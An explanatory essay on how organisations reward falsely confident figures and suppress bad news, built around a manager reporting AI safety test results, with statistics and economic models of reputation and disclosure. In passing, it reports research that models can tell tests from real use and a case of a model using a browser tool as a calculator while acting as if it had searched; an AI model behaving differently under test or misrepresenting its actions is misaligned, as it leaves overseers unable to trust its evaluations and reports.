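# Why organisations reward confident numbers over honest uncertainty, and how bad news is held back

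## The question, the terms and one worked example

People at the top of an organisation seldom see the evidence behind their decisions. They rely on reports from managers, engineers and analysts, who have to condense many results into a few sentences. Economists, psychologists and sociologists have studied what happens to doubt and unwelcome findings as reports move up. A common claim is that organisations reward people who report a single firm number and penalise those who explain how little the data show. If so, those who decide whether to launch a rocket or release an AI system will often work from numbers that look more solid than they are. The questions are why this would happen and how far the claim is true.

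### Three hundred runs without a failure

Suppose a manager must report to the review meeting that decides whether her company releases an AI system. Her team has run the system 300 times on tasks where it might do something harmful, such as deleting a customer's files, and it never did. She could say that the failure rate is 0%. That is correct for the 300 runs, but it describes the system poorly, because a system that fails once in every thousand uses would still get through 300 runs without a failure about three times in four.

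A more honest report begins by asking which failure rates the clean result makes implausible. Call the true rate p, and assume that each run has the same chance of failing, whatever happened in the others. The chance that one run goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that 300 in a row go well is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance shrinks as p grows. Setting it at 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with what the team saw:

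(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

Statisticians call this figure the 95% upper bound. A shortcut for estimating it is 3/n, where n is the number of clean runs, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged fellow surgeons to remember the shortcut, which they credited to the statistician Hanley. Surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications, and some concluded that the technique was safe. Eypasch and colleagues calculated the upper bounds for published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The bounds ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

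(Someone who checks the manager's arithmetic with statistical software may get 1.2% instead. Many programs compute a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With no failures there is no lower end to be wrong about, so, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains, the result is really a 97.5% bound.)

The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of uses, a calculation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sets out for language models. At a 1% failure rate, a million uses would bring 10,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, but the manager's test cannot rule out that many. To lower the bound to ten failures in a million uses, her team would need about 300,000 clean runs. Typical test sets contain only hundreds to thousands of queries,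 while language models in use receive billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

All of this assumes that the tests resemble real use. They may not, and more runs of the same kind would not fix that. Jones and colleagues distinguish between tests that miss failures because they are too small and tests that miss them because real queries differ from test queries. Both problems are data limits, meaning known reasons why the data may not answer the question.

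Recent work on AI systems shows how much a mismatch between testing and real use can matter. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) starts from the problem that capable models can tell a test from real use, which weakens any conclusion about safety. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) gave transcripts to a model and asked it to pick out the tests. It classed at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. To address this, the team took real conversations from an earlier release and had the new model write the next reply. Even so, they badly underestimated how often the model would use a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found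 35.2 after release. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live product.

The manager should also ask whether her team would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, lists this among the questions to ask about any report of zero events, along with how many patients the researchers followed and for how long. If her team's checks catch only half of all failures, the bound is about 2%.

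She might then honestly report that there were no failures in 300 runs, and that the failure rate under test conditions is probably below 1%, which would allow up to 10,000 failures in a million uses. She might add that nobody yet knows how closely the test conditions match real use.

### What she believes and what she states

The figure of 0% is a point estimate, a single number with no indication of how far off it may be. "Between 0% and 1%, with 95% confidence" is an interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the true value. In standard statistics, the 95% describes how reliable the method is: upper bounds calculated this way will lie above the true rate at least 95 times in 100.

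It takes many reports to show whether a person's confidence deserves trust. The test is calibration, the match between stated confidence and results. If the manager is well calibrated, about 90% of the things she calls 90% likely will happen. As part of their method, Williams and colleagues measured the same misbehaviours again after release and compared the rates with their forecasts.

People often fail this kind of check through overprecision, which means being surer of their information than its accuracy justifies. Moore and Schatz (2020), in *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, asked people to guess strangers' weights from photographs and say how likely each guess was to be within ten pounds. Average confidence was 66%, but only 36% of the guesses were that close. The result depends on how researchers ask, though. When Moore and Schatz asked another group for ranges with a 50%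 chance of containing the answer, about two-thirds of the ranges contained it, so they were too wide.

The manager would be overprecise if she gave a range of 0% to 0.1%, since it would take about 3,000 clean runs to support that range. She might believe it, or she might know better and say it because the people in the meeting like it. They would hear the same words either way. The remedies differ, because feedback may help someone who has misjudged the evidence but does little for someone who has judged it correctly and reports something else.

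### Three ways the honest report can cost her

The honest report may make her look less able. The people at the meeting cannot see her competence, so they infer it from a signal, something observable that they take to reveal a hidden quality. An answer of 0% may suggest that she has mastered the subject. "Up to 10,000, and the tests may not be realistic" may sound like unfinished work, even if her tests were better than anyone else's. Some of the people listening may also influence her next promotion. Economists use the term career concerns for the way people's behaviour changes when they want to look able to those who decide their future.

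The manager's report is also unwelcome because it gives the product team, which wants to release, a reason to wait. Psychologists call the tendency to pass on good news more readily and fully than bad news the MUM effect, from "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, traces the name to Rosen and Tesser in 1970 and argues that the reluctance need not be selfish, since messengers may also fear distressing the recipient. The manager may soften her report partly to spare a colleague who has given two years to the product.

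She is likely to be asked, "So you have no evidence of a problem?", and she has none. Whether the release goes ahead then depends on the burden of proof, meaning who must show what before a decision. If the company expects doubters to show danger, her report has no effect and the release goes ahead. If it expects those who want the release to show safety, the same report stops the release until someone runs more tests. Chemical Processing's *Challenger Disaster 40 Years Later* recommends the second rule to industrial engineers. Some industries have made it a formal practice through the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

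Medical researchers have long mistaken a lack of evidence for a difference for evidence that there is none. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. The trial had only a 5% chance of detecting the difference that its designers considered worthwhile. It found no significant difference, and the researchers declared the treatments equally effective, even though their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. Altman and Bland advise anyone who hears that there is "no evidence" of harm to ask first whether there is any information at all.

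Requiring doubters to prove there is a problem also rewards teams for testing less. If the true failure rate is 1%, a team that does 300 runs has about a 5% chance of seeing no failures, while a team that does only 30 has about a 74% chance. The second team can usually say that it found no evidence of a problem.

The opposite rule, requiring proof of zero failures, would prevent any release because, as Altman and Bland concede, nobody can prove that a risk is absent. The company needs a stated standard instead, such as at most one failure in 1,000 uses. Showing that takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. Such standards can loosen over time. The company might let one product through with 300 runs because the deadline is close. Nothing bad happens, so 300 becomes the usual number, and a year later someone asks for an exception at 200. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this normalisation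 of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to accept a departure from its own safety standard.

### Uncertainty and bad news

Uncertainty and bad news are different things, though an honest safety report usually involves both. If the system had failed in 150 of the 300 runs, the manager would have a fairly firm number, 50% give or take six points, and it would be terrible news. A firm number can be as hard to deliver as a vague one. In Dibble's experiment, students imagined that they had glimpsed a friend's exact exam score, so they had no doubt about the facts. Their reluctance to share it averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale when the friend had failed, and 2.27 when the friend had passed.

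Suppose instead that the team tries a new safeguard and reports that it prevents between 30% and 90% of failures. That interval is very wide, but any value in it would be good news.

People are often penalised for admitting uncertainty and for bringing bad news at the same time. One reason is that when a test finds no failures, the observed failure rate is already the best possible, so an honest interval around it can only add worse possibilities, and stating the uncertainty becomes bad news. Both also tend to lead to a request for more time and money, which the people in the meeting did not want to hear. Listeners may also suspect that a vague answer hides a bad one, since a person with something to hide has a reason to be vague. This makes evidence hard to interpret. If people in a meeting react badly to the manager's report, an observer cannot tell from that alone whether they disliked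 the doubt or the delay.

### The case for a firm number

The people who ask for a single number often have good reasons. The company must release the system or hold it back, and someone has to decide how many support staff to hire. A range of 0 to 10,000 failures doesn't help much with either decision.

The upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that 95% bounds, chosen out of caution, may backfire when someone uses them in further calculations, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Suppose a rival system has come through 3,000 clean runs. Its bound is 0.1%, so it looks ten times safer than the manager's, although neither system has ever failed. The bounds differ because the rival has been tested more. As Eypasch and colleagues also pointed out, a wider interval from a smaller sample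 does not mean a higher true risk.

A candid manager would also use what she knows about earlier versions. If they failed about once in 5,000 uses and nothing important has changed, one in 5,000 is a better single estimate than either 0% or 1%. That rate implies about 200 failures in a million uses, and 300 clean runs barely change it. She could report both the estimate and the bound.

Hedging can also be an excuse for not checking. "The tests may not resemble real use" is true of almost any test, and a manager who says it when she could have checked in a week is avoiding the work. It also protects her, because whatever happens later, she can say she gave a warning. It would be more useful to explain how the tests differ from real use, which way the difference probably pushes the number, and what it would take to check.

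A short, firm answer is also sometimes justified. After three million runs in realistic conditions without a failure, a speaker can fairly say "fewer than one in a million". Listeners seem to adjust their expectations somewhat to the subject. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, most people expect precision in some fields, such as medicine, and not in others, such as political forecasting. Reviewers are sensible to distrust a vague answer to a question that has a precise one, but they go wrong when they want more precision than the tests can supply.

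Economists have studied the problem with formal models, and psychologists have run experiments on listeners and speakers. Other evidence comes from studies of meetings, workplace records and surveys, accident investigations, and recent events at AI companies. Researchers have also tested remedies.

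## Models of reputation: when it pays to sound certain

The release manager had reason to worry that an honest range would make her look less able. Economists have built formal models of this worry, starting from the point that a signal works when people who have the hidden quality find it easier to send than people who lack it. This is why a fast marathon time is good evidence of fitness. In some models of career concerns, which follow the economist Bengt Holmström, managers care only about what others believe about their ability.

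Saying "below 0.1%" takes no more effort than saying "below 1%", though it sounds more confident. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that take no money or effort to make. Listeners have reason to believe such claims only if something stops weak managers from making them too.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the incentive arises. Suppose half of a company's managers are skilled and half are weak. Skilled managers run better tests, so they get a narrow estimate 80% of the time, compared with 30% for weak managers. The rest of the time, an honest manager would report a wide interval. The people who decide on promotions know these percentages but cannot tell who is skilled.

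If every manager reports honestly, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a manager is skilled after each kind of report:

After a tight number: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

After a wide interval: (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.10 / 0.45 ≈ 22%

The listeners in this example draw the right conclusion from what they know, and they are neither gullible nor averse to doubt. Even so, when a skilled manager has poor data and admits it, their estimate of the chance that she is skilled falls from 50% to 22%, just as it would for a weak manager. If she claims a precise number instead, it rises to 73%.

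Other managers with wide intervals can work this out too. If all of them bluff, everyone claims a tight number, the claim no longer separates skilled from weak, and listeners' belief that a manager is skilled stays at 50%, so no one gains. But if one manager stops bluffing, listeners who take her wide interval at face value will lower their belief to 22%.

The risk of exposure might stop her from bluffing. Suppose exposure has probability q and takes her reputation to zero. Bluffing then leaves her with 50% × (1 − q) on average, while honesty leaves her with 22%, so she gains by bluffing unless q exceeds 1 − 0.22/0.50, or about 56%. If listeners also give extra credit to claims that survive a check, the threshold is about 64%. In a company where everyone else is honest, a successful bluff leaves her with 73%, so exposure would have to be more than about 69% likely to deter her.

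When everyone bluffs, listeners know the claims are empty, so their judgments of each person's skill are still right on average. But the company no longer knows which estimates were precise, and so cannot tell which products need more testing.

The assumption that exposure reduces a manager's reputation to zero is harsh. Suppose everyone with a wide interval bluffs and a check exposes one of them. Listeners learn that her interval was wide, and 22% of managers with wide intervals are skilled. If they reason only about skill, their belief that she is skilled should fall to 22%, the same as if she had been honest. She therefore loses nothing by bluffing, however likely exposure is, and gains whenever she escapes it. Deterrence has to come from something else, such as the company dismissing people who mislead it.

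### Checking the answer and checking the question

Backus and Little (2018), in *I Don't Know*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model. A decision-maker asks an expert a question with two possible answers. Some questions are unanswerable. Good experts learn whether the question is answerable and, if it is, the answer. Bad experts learn neither. The decision-maker then acts on the advice and forms a view of the expert.

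In this model, the decision-maker benefits when an expert admits ignorance. Suppose the two answers are equally likely and the decision-maker can choose a compromise between the two extreme actions. Backus and Little score the right extreme as 1 and the wrong one as 0. The compromise scores 0.75, because large errors are penalised disproportionately. Acting on an expert's confident guess scores only 0.5 on average.

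Backus and Little first suppose that experts care only about their reputation. If nobody checks anything, their advice carries no information, even when they know the answer. Checking later whether the answer was right helps, but it is not enough to make uninformed experts say "I don't know". An expert who guesses wrong reveals only that he did not know, which admitting it would also have revealed, and he might guess right. Experts might admit ignorance if listeners believed the worst of anyone caught guessing, but Backus and Little rule this out as a threat that reasonable listeners would not carry out, since good experts facing an unanswerable question are in the same position as bad ones.

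They find that a different check can work, in which the decision-maker learns afterwards whether the question was answerable. A good expert can then say "I don't know" because he expects the check to show that the question had no answer. A bad expert cannot tell what the check will show, and if he guesses, he may turn out to have answered an unanswerable question. Honest reporting also requires that the decision-maker check the answer, or that the experts care at least a little about the decision itself.

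The release manager's case fits this well. Her failure rate may stay unknown for months, but anyone who understands testing can see at once that 300 clean runs cannot support a number much below 1%. Such a reviewer would protect a manager who reported 1% and embarrass one who claimed 0.1%. Backus and Little similarly conclude that companies should have experts managed by other experts on difficult questions. A boss who looks only at results cannot distinguish a weak employee from a skilled one with a hard problem.

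### Copying colleagues and clinging to old decisions

Reputation can also distort how managers use their information when several decide in turn or one decides repeatedly. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) presents the best-known model of the first situation. In it, managers copy one another's investments and ignore their own substantial information, which is bad for society but rational for the managers. Each manager is either smart, with useful private information, or dumb, with worthless information, and nobody, including the manager, knows which. Scharfstein and Stein assumed that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes because they respond to the same misleading evidence. A manager who contradicts a colleague therefore makes both look dumb, while two managers who are wrong together can still look smart.

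Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment published under the same title, showed that copying does not require shared mistakes. In an invented example that illustrates their argument, a project has a 55% chance of success, and each manager's private information is right 60% of the time. The first manager gets good news and invests, so anyone watching now puts the chance at about 65%. The second manager gets bad news, which cancels the good news and brings the chance back to 55%. He still thinks success is more likely than failure, so investing gives him the better chance of looking right. If success earns $1 million and failure loses $1.5 million, he expects the project to lose $125,000 and would refuse it if the money were his own.

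The second manager would have invested whatever he had learned, so the two investments are not two independent opinions. Similarly, in a release meeting, a second team's agreement that a system is safe might add no evidence. But agreement alone does not show that managers are protecting their careers. Ottaviani and Sørensen compare this copying with that of investors who care only about profit, who also copy once earlier decisions contain more evidence than any one person's information.

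In Prendergast and Stole (1996), *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, a manager makes a series of investment decisions on one project and wants to look like a fast learner. Fast learners have good information early and act on it strongly, so a new manager exaggerates what she knows by reacting more strongly than her information justifies. Later, the same motive makes her too reluctant to change her investments when new information arrives, because a reversal suggests that her early information was poor. Prendergast and Stole get both results without assuming that managers are especially afraid of failure or eager for success.

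Both models concern investments, so applying them to spoken reports is an inference. It is a natural one, because a large early investment and a tight estimate both suggest that the manager is sure. Someone who has told a meeting that the failure rate is "below 0.1%" would face similar pressure a year later if failures began to accumulate.

*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines two motives of professional forecasters in one model, the wish to seem well informed and competition to be the most accurate. A forecaster who cares about her reputation may stay close to what everyone already expects, because an outlying forecast is more likely to be wrong. In a contest that rewards only the most accurate forecaster, she may move away from the consensus, because a winner who agreed with everyone else has to share the prize.

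### When reputation favours caution

In the models so far, people with weak evidence mostly gain by sounding surer than they are. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich, 2025) describes a setting where the incentive runs the other way. An adviser privately judges how likely a project is to succeed, then recommends either the project or a safe alternative, and the organisation follows the advice. If the project goes ahead, everyone sees whether it works. If the organisation takes the safe option, nobody finds out what the project would have done. A failed project can therefore be traced to the adviser's recommendation, while passing over a good project leaves no evidence of a mistake.

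In this model, safe advice reveals nothing about the adviser's ability, so his reputation doesn't change. Recommending the project raises his reputation if it succeeds and lowers it if it fails. These effects cancel out on average across all advisers who recommend projects, but not for an adviser who is only just confident enough to recommend one. His project is less likely to succeed than the typical recommender's, but listeners cannot see this and judge the outcome as if he were typical. He should therefore expect to lose reputation by recommending it.

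Lukyanov and colleagues give a numerical example in which half of advisers have high ability and a failure costs the organisation as much as a success earns. The organisation would like to hear about every project with at least a 50% chance of success, but advisers recommend only those they think at least 52.5% likely to succeed. At that threshold, the paper's formulas imply that success raises the perceived chance that an adviser has high ability from 50% to about 56%, while failure lowers it to about 39%. An adviser who is 52.5% sure of success therefore expects that figure to average about 48% if he recommends the project, two points lower than if he plays safe. His own stake in the project just makes up for this loss. The distortion is small with these numbers, which Lukyanov and colleagues chose to check their theory and do not offer as evidence. It would grow if advisers cared more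 about their careers relative to the project's success.

Their remedy is to protect advisers after failures. In the illustration this costs about 39% less than a bonus for success, because the bonus goes mostly to confident advisers, who would have recommended their projects anyway, while protection goes disproportionately to the hesitant ones, whose behaviour the organisation wants to change. The protection need not be cash. A guarantee that an adviser will keep her job after a reasonable project fails has the same effect.

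This result and the worked example differ mainly in what happens after each kind of report. In the worked example, a wide interval counts against the manager immediately, while a bluff may never be discovered. In the model of Lukyanov and colleagues, every bold recommendation is tested against the outcome, and caution does the adviser no harm. People therefore have reason to sound certain under the first conditions and to be cautious under the second. The same manager can feel both pressures. If her company compares failure rates after release with the forecasts, she has reason not to promise "below 0.1%". If she recommends a delay, no one will learn whether the release would have gone well, so her advice cannot be proved wrong, although her colleagues may still take the delay as a sign that her tests were poor.

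The effect also depends on whether advisers know their own ability. Lukyanov and colleagues assume they do not, but note Chen's 2015 finding that the effect can reverse when they do, so that organisations end up with too many risky projects.

*Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) shows that the shape of the rewards also matters. An expert may say "take the action" or add a condition, such as "take it only if this symptom appears". The condition is useful only if the expert is competent. Adding it makes the advice better on average, but it also lets the person he advises learn from the outcome whether he is competent. Unconditional advice reveals nothing about him, much like safe advice in the model of Lukyanov and colleagues.

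In one of Davies's cases, the expert starts with an estimated 25% chance of being competent. If he adds the condition, the estimate rises to 37.5% when the advice proves right and falls to about 6% when it proves wrong. The average is still 25%, so an expert whose pay rises in step with his reputation loses nothing by adding the condition, and he adds it because he wants the advice to be good. An expert who has more to lose from a fall than to gain from an equal rise may leave it out. For example, he may keep his job as long as he looks no worse than a replacement. He already meets that standard, so adding the condition can only put his job at risk.

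The same reasoning suggests that someone who needs to look clearly better than average to win a promotion should welcome the test. Davies's result also shows that it is hard to infer people's motives from their reports. An unconditional "release it" sounds bold, but the person saying it may be avoiding any statement specific enough to test.

### Organisations that prefer overconfident employees

In all of these models, people weigh their information correctly, even when they do not know their own ability, and then choose what to do with it. An organisation might also hire people who sincerely overrate their information. *Confidence and Organizations* (Espitia, January 2026) argues that it might do so knowingly, even when a well-calibrated candidate is available, because overconfidence may correct for another fault, responding too little to information.

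In one of his examples, a chief executive lets a middle manager decide rewards. The manager has imperfect evidence of a subordinate's performance and is reluctant to treat poor performers harshly. In an illustration with invented figures, the chief executive wants to pay a good performer a $10,000 bonus and a poor one nothing. The manager agrees about good performers but would give a poor one $2,500. Good and poor performers are equally common, and the evidence is right 80% of the time.

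| | Bonus after bad evidence | Bonus after good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What the chief executive would pay | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Well-calibrated manager | $4,000 | $8,500 |
| Manager who thinks the evidence is 90% reliable | $3,250 | $9,250 |

Both managers overpay by $1,250 on average. The calibrated one raises the bonus by only $4,500 between bad and good evidence, while the chief executive wants a difference of $6,000. The overconfident one gets the difference right and overpays by $1,250 each time. Espitia assumes, as economists often do, that the organisation's loss rises with the square of the error. A steady error of $1,250 therefore produces a smaller average loss than errors of $2,000 and $500, so the chief executive prefers the overconfident manager.

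The result reverses when a calibrated employee would respond too strongly to evidence. In Espitia's other example, the director of a nuclear power plant hires a risk manager, who decides how much effort to spend on reducing risk. They agree about what to do when an accident is likely, but when the risk is low the manager sees less need for precautions than the director. After reassuring evidence, a calibrated manager would cut precautions further than the director wants. The director does better with an underconfident manager, who doubts the evidence and keeps more of the precautions. If the disagreement between organisation and employee is the same whatever the evidence shows, a calibrated employee is best.

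According to Gervais, Heaton and Odean, firms also have reason to like overconfident managers because such managers commit themselves to learning about projects. They also find that too much overconfidence harms managers by leading them to accept pay contracts that expose them to excessive risk.

Espitia's argument is about an employee who makes the decision himself, in an organisation that knows he is overconfident and allows for it. The release manager reports to people who make the decision, and they may take her number at face value. An organisation that gains from an overconfident decision-maker would not necessarily gain from overconfident reports.

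### What the models leave open

These models show that rational people can have a reason to hide uncertainty, even if nobody is vain and listeners have no prejudice against doubt. Psychologists have tested separately, in experiments, whether listeners have such a prejudice. The models also explain why asking people to be honest may achieve little, since in the worked example a manager who is the only one to admit a wide interval is worse off for doing so.

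These models cannot show how common or how strong the incentive is, because their results depend on values that theorists choose. In the worked example, skilled managers were much more likely than weak ones to have tight estimates. Suppose instead that precision depends mostly on the problem, so that skilled managers have a tight estimate 50% of the time and weak ones 45%. A wide interval then lowers the belief in a manager's skill only from 50% to about 48%, and a 5% chance of exposure is enough to deter bluffing. Which case is closer to real managers is an empirical question about how testing works in a particular company.

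Real behaviour also seldom fits only one model. Backus and Little quote the economist Steven Levitt as saying he could count on one hand the times he had heard someone in a company tell a boss "I don't know" about a question they might be expected to answer. Backus and Little's model would predict this when nobody checks whether questions are answerable, but employees who sincerely believed they knew the answers would also rarely say "I don't know".

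## Models of disclosure: when it pays to keep bad news back

The models of reputation deal with claims that anyone can make, such as a narrow estimate without the tests to support it. Bad news is often a record that a reviewer can check, such as the log of a failed test. A manager who mentions the log cannot easily misstate it, but she can leave it out. Economists study this choice with models of disclosure, in which people may stay silent or be vague but may not lie.

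### Why silence should not work

The best-known result in this field is that hiding bad news should fail. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers know that he knows the number. If he says a box holds at least six apples, they can conclude that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven, he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume the box is empty.

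The same reasoning applies to managers who each have a test score between 0 and 1, where 1 is best, if their boss knows that the scores exist. Suppose that every score is equally likely and that all the managers at first stay silent. The boss can only assume the average, 0.5, for each of them, so managers with scores above 0.5 gain by showing them. The boss then lowers his estimate for those still silent to 0.25. Now managers with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by showing theirs, and the estimate for the rest falls to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a manager with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by speaking. A boss who understands it will treat silence as a sign of the worst result from the start. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls this attitude "extreme skepticism".

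Unravelling stops early if disclosure has a cost. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a set of teaching slides, goes through a model of this kind by the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia. If disclosure costs 0.1 in the example above, managers with scores below 0.2 stay silent. A manager with a score of exactly 0.2 ends up with 0.1 either way, because disclosing leaves 0.1 after the cost and a silent manager is judged at 0.1, the average of the scores between 0 and 0.2. For the release manager, the equivalent of this cost might be the weeks of extra work that follow any report of a fault.

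Listeners also have limited time. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts a salesman has, and finds that the salesman may then report just the most favourable ones. A manager with 20 test scores and room for three on a slide would show the best three, which would average about 0.9 even if all 20 were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Milgrom's buyer allows for this by assuming that every missing fact is no better than the worst one shown, but a boss who thinks there were only three tests cannot do so.

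### When the boss does not know whether a result exists

In the main version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom left open what happens when the buyer cannot check it. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as annual earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm later earns. In his model, as Jiang describes it, the market does not know whether the manager has any information, and a manager who has none can only stay silent.

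Suppose again that every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely, but that there is a 50% chance that no score exists. The manager will show her score if it is higher than the boss's estimate of a manager who says nothing. Call that estimate x. The silent managers are those with no score, who make up half of all managers and whose projects are worth 0.5 on average, and those hiding a score below x, who make up 0.5x of all managers and average x/2. The boss's estimate is the average over both groups:

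x = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5x × x/2) / (0.5 + 0.5x)

This simplifies to x² + 2x − 1 = 0, so x = √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and managers hide every score below that.

When the boss in this example hears nothing, he knows there is a 29% chance that the manager is hiding a score, and his estimate is right on average. But he cannot tell which managers are hiding one, so a manager with a score of 0.05 gets the same 0.41 as a manager who has no score. The manager with no score is worse off as a result, because the boss would have put her at 0.5 if nobody hid their scores.

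Even a small doubt about whether a score exists lets its holder keep back a good deal of bad news. If p is the chance that no score exists, the threshold for disclosure in this example is √p / (1 + √p).

| Chance that no score exists | Managers hide scores below |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 0.24 |
| 1% | 0.09 |

Even a boss who is 99% sure that a score exists will not hear about the worst 9% of scores.

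The models concern results, not the limits of the data, but one can infer that the same logic applies to limits. Everyone at the release meeting knows that a test produces a failure rate, so they would be suspicious if it were missing. Few of them would know whether anyone had compared the test tasks with real customers' requests, or had checked if the system could tell that it was being tested. If the manager's team ran these checks and she kept an awkward answer to herself, the people above her could not tell her team from one that had never checked. They cannot be suspicious about a check they have never heard of. A standard list of questions would help, because a manager would then have to answer or lie. But it could also give her a reason not to run the checks, since she cannot be made to report what she does not know.

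Bad news from an outside source can also lead managers to release information they had withheld. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) shows that they may do so because the information is less bad than investors now fear. In the worked case, suppose an outside report establishes, before the manager can speak, that the project belongs in the bottom half of the scale. The threshold for disclosure falls to 0.21, so she would now disclose a score of 0.3 that she would otherwise have hidden. A sudden disclosure after an outside report may therefore mean that the company had the information all along.

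*Not Only What but also When* adds the choice of timing by extending Dye's model to two periods and two pieces of information. Its example is a drug company that has clinical trial results but need not publish them promptly. Someone deciding whether to reveal one result must consider that another may arrive later.

In Marinovic and Varas (2016), *No news is good news*, firms risk lawsuits if they fail to disclose bad news. This makes silence more reassuring, so firms disclose less good news. Marinovic and Varas still conclude that stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to investors.

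### Agreeing with the supervisor

A manager with bad news may also change her report to match what her supervisor already believes. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) attributes this to subjective evaluation, in which supervisors judge work by their own opinions because they have no objective measure of it. Firms use these evaluations to make people work hard, but they also give people a reason to conform.

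In a simplified example with invented numbers, a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. An engineer who tests it properly gets the right answer 80% of the time, and his supervisor's quick look gets it right 70% of the time. Nobody will ever learn the truth, so the supervisor pays him a bonus if his answer matches hers. If he guesses, they match half the time. If he tests properly, they match 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3), so a large enough bonus persuades him to do the tests.

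Now suppose he hears a rumour about what she thinks, and such rumours are right 90% of the time. His tests suggest the system is unsafe, but the rumour is that she thinks it is safe. If he says "safe", he has about an 85% chance of the bonus, so he says it. Yet given everything he knows, including the rumour, the system is about 67% likely to be unsafe.

A smaller bonus would give a worker less reason to bend his report, but also less reason to run the tests. Prendergast shows that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, and that the pressure to conform probably leads to more centralised decisions. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, similarly find that firms respond to favouritism by tying pay less closely to performance. They note that checking supervisors' decisions directly can create "yes men".

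Other economists dispute the trade-off between hard work and honesty. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) show that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can get both. Flat pay is therefore not the only way to get honesty, though the proof does not establish whether real firms write such contracts.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* makes a different objection. In Prendergast's model, a supervisor should hide her opinion until the report is in, because an employee who knows it has no reason to do the work. Yet supervisors surrounded by yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests they do so because their own bosses will think less of a supervisor whose staff disagree with her. If so, agreement suits both supervisor and employee, and better contracts for the employee would not change much.

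Advisers may also distort their advice even when no bonus is at stake. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), an adviser shares the decision-maker's preferences among projects but gives no weight to what she would gain by rejecting them all. To prevent that, he favours projects that look better, even when another would be better for both of them.

### Paying for an early warning

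Many projects eventually succeed or fail visibly, so a firm can pay for results, but it also wants to hear early when a project is in trouble. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, model a manager who decides how hard to work on a project, privately learns its chance of success, and then reports to a boss who may act on the report.

If the boss responds to a warning without changing the project, she doesn't have to pay the manager extra to warn her. For example, she might license another firm's technology as insurance and let the project run. She can then pay him according to the outcome, whatever he told her, so he has no reason to hide anything.

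If a warning could lead the boss to cancel the project, a manager who earns a bonus only for success will keep quiet as long as success is still possible. The boss must therefore pay for warnings too. Levitt and Snyder find that the best contract pays most for success, less for a warning that leads to cancellation, and least for a failure without warning.

The following example applies their formulas to invented figures. Avoiding hard work is worth $1,000 to the manager. If he doesn't work hard, his project's chance of success is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. If he does, higher chances become more common and the average rises from 50% to 67%. Success earns the company $100,000 and failure loses it $100,000, so a project with less than a 50% chance of success loses money on average.

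| The boss cancels when the chance of success is | Bonus for success | Bonus for a warning | Average cost of bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $6,000 | None | $4,000 |
| Below 40% | $9,260 | $3,700 | $6,370 |
| Below 50% | $12,000 | $6,000 | $8,500 |

Under the second contract, a manager who sees a 30% chance of success can expect to earn about $2,780 if he says nothing and $3,700 if he speaks up. But the warning bonus also rewards a lazy manager with a poor project, and once the boss cancels the project, she never learns how it would have turned out. She therefore has to offer a larger bonus for success to keep the manager working.

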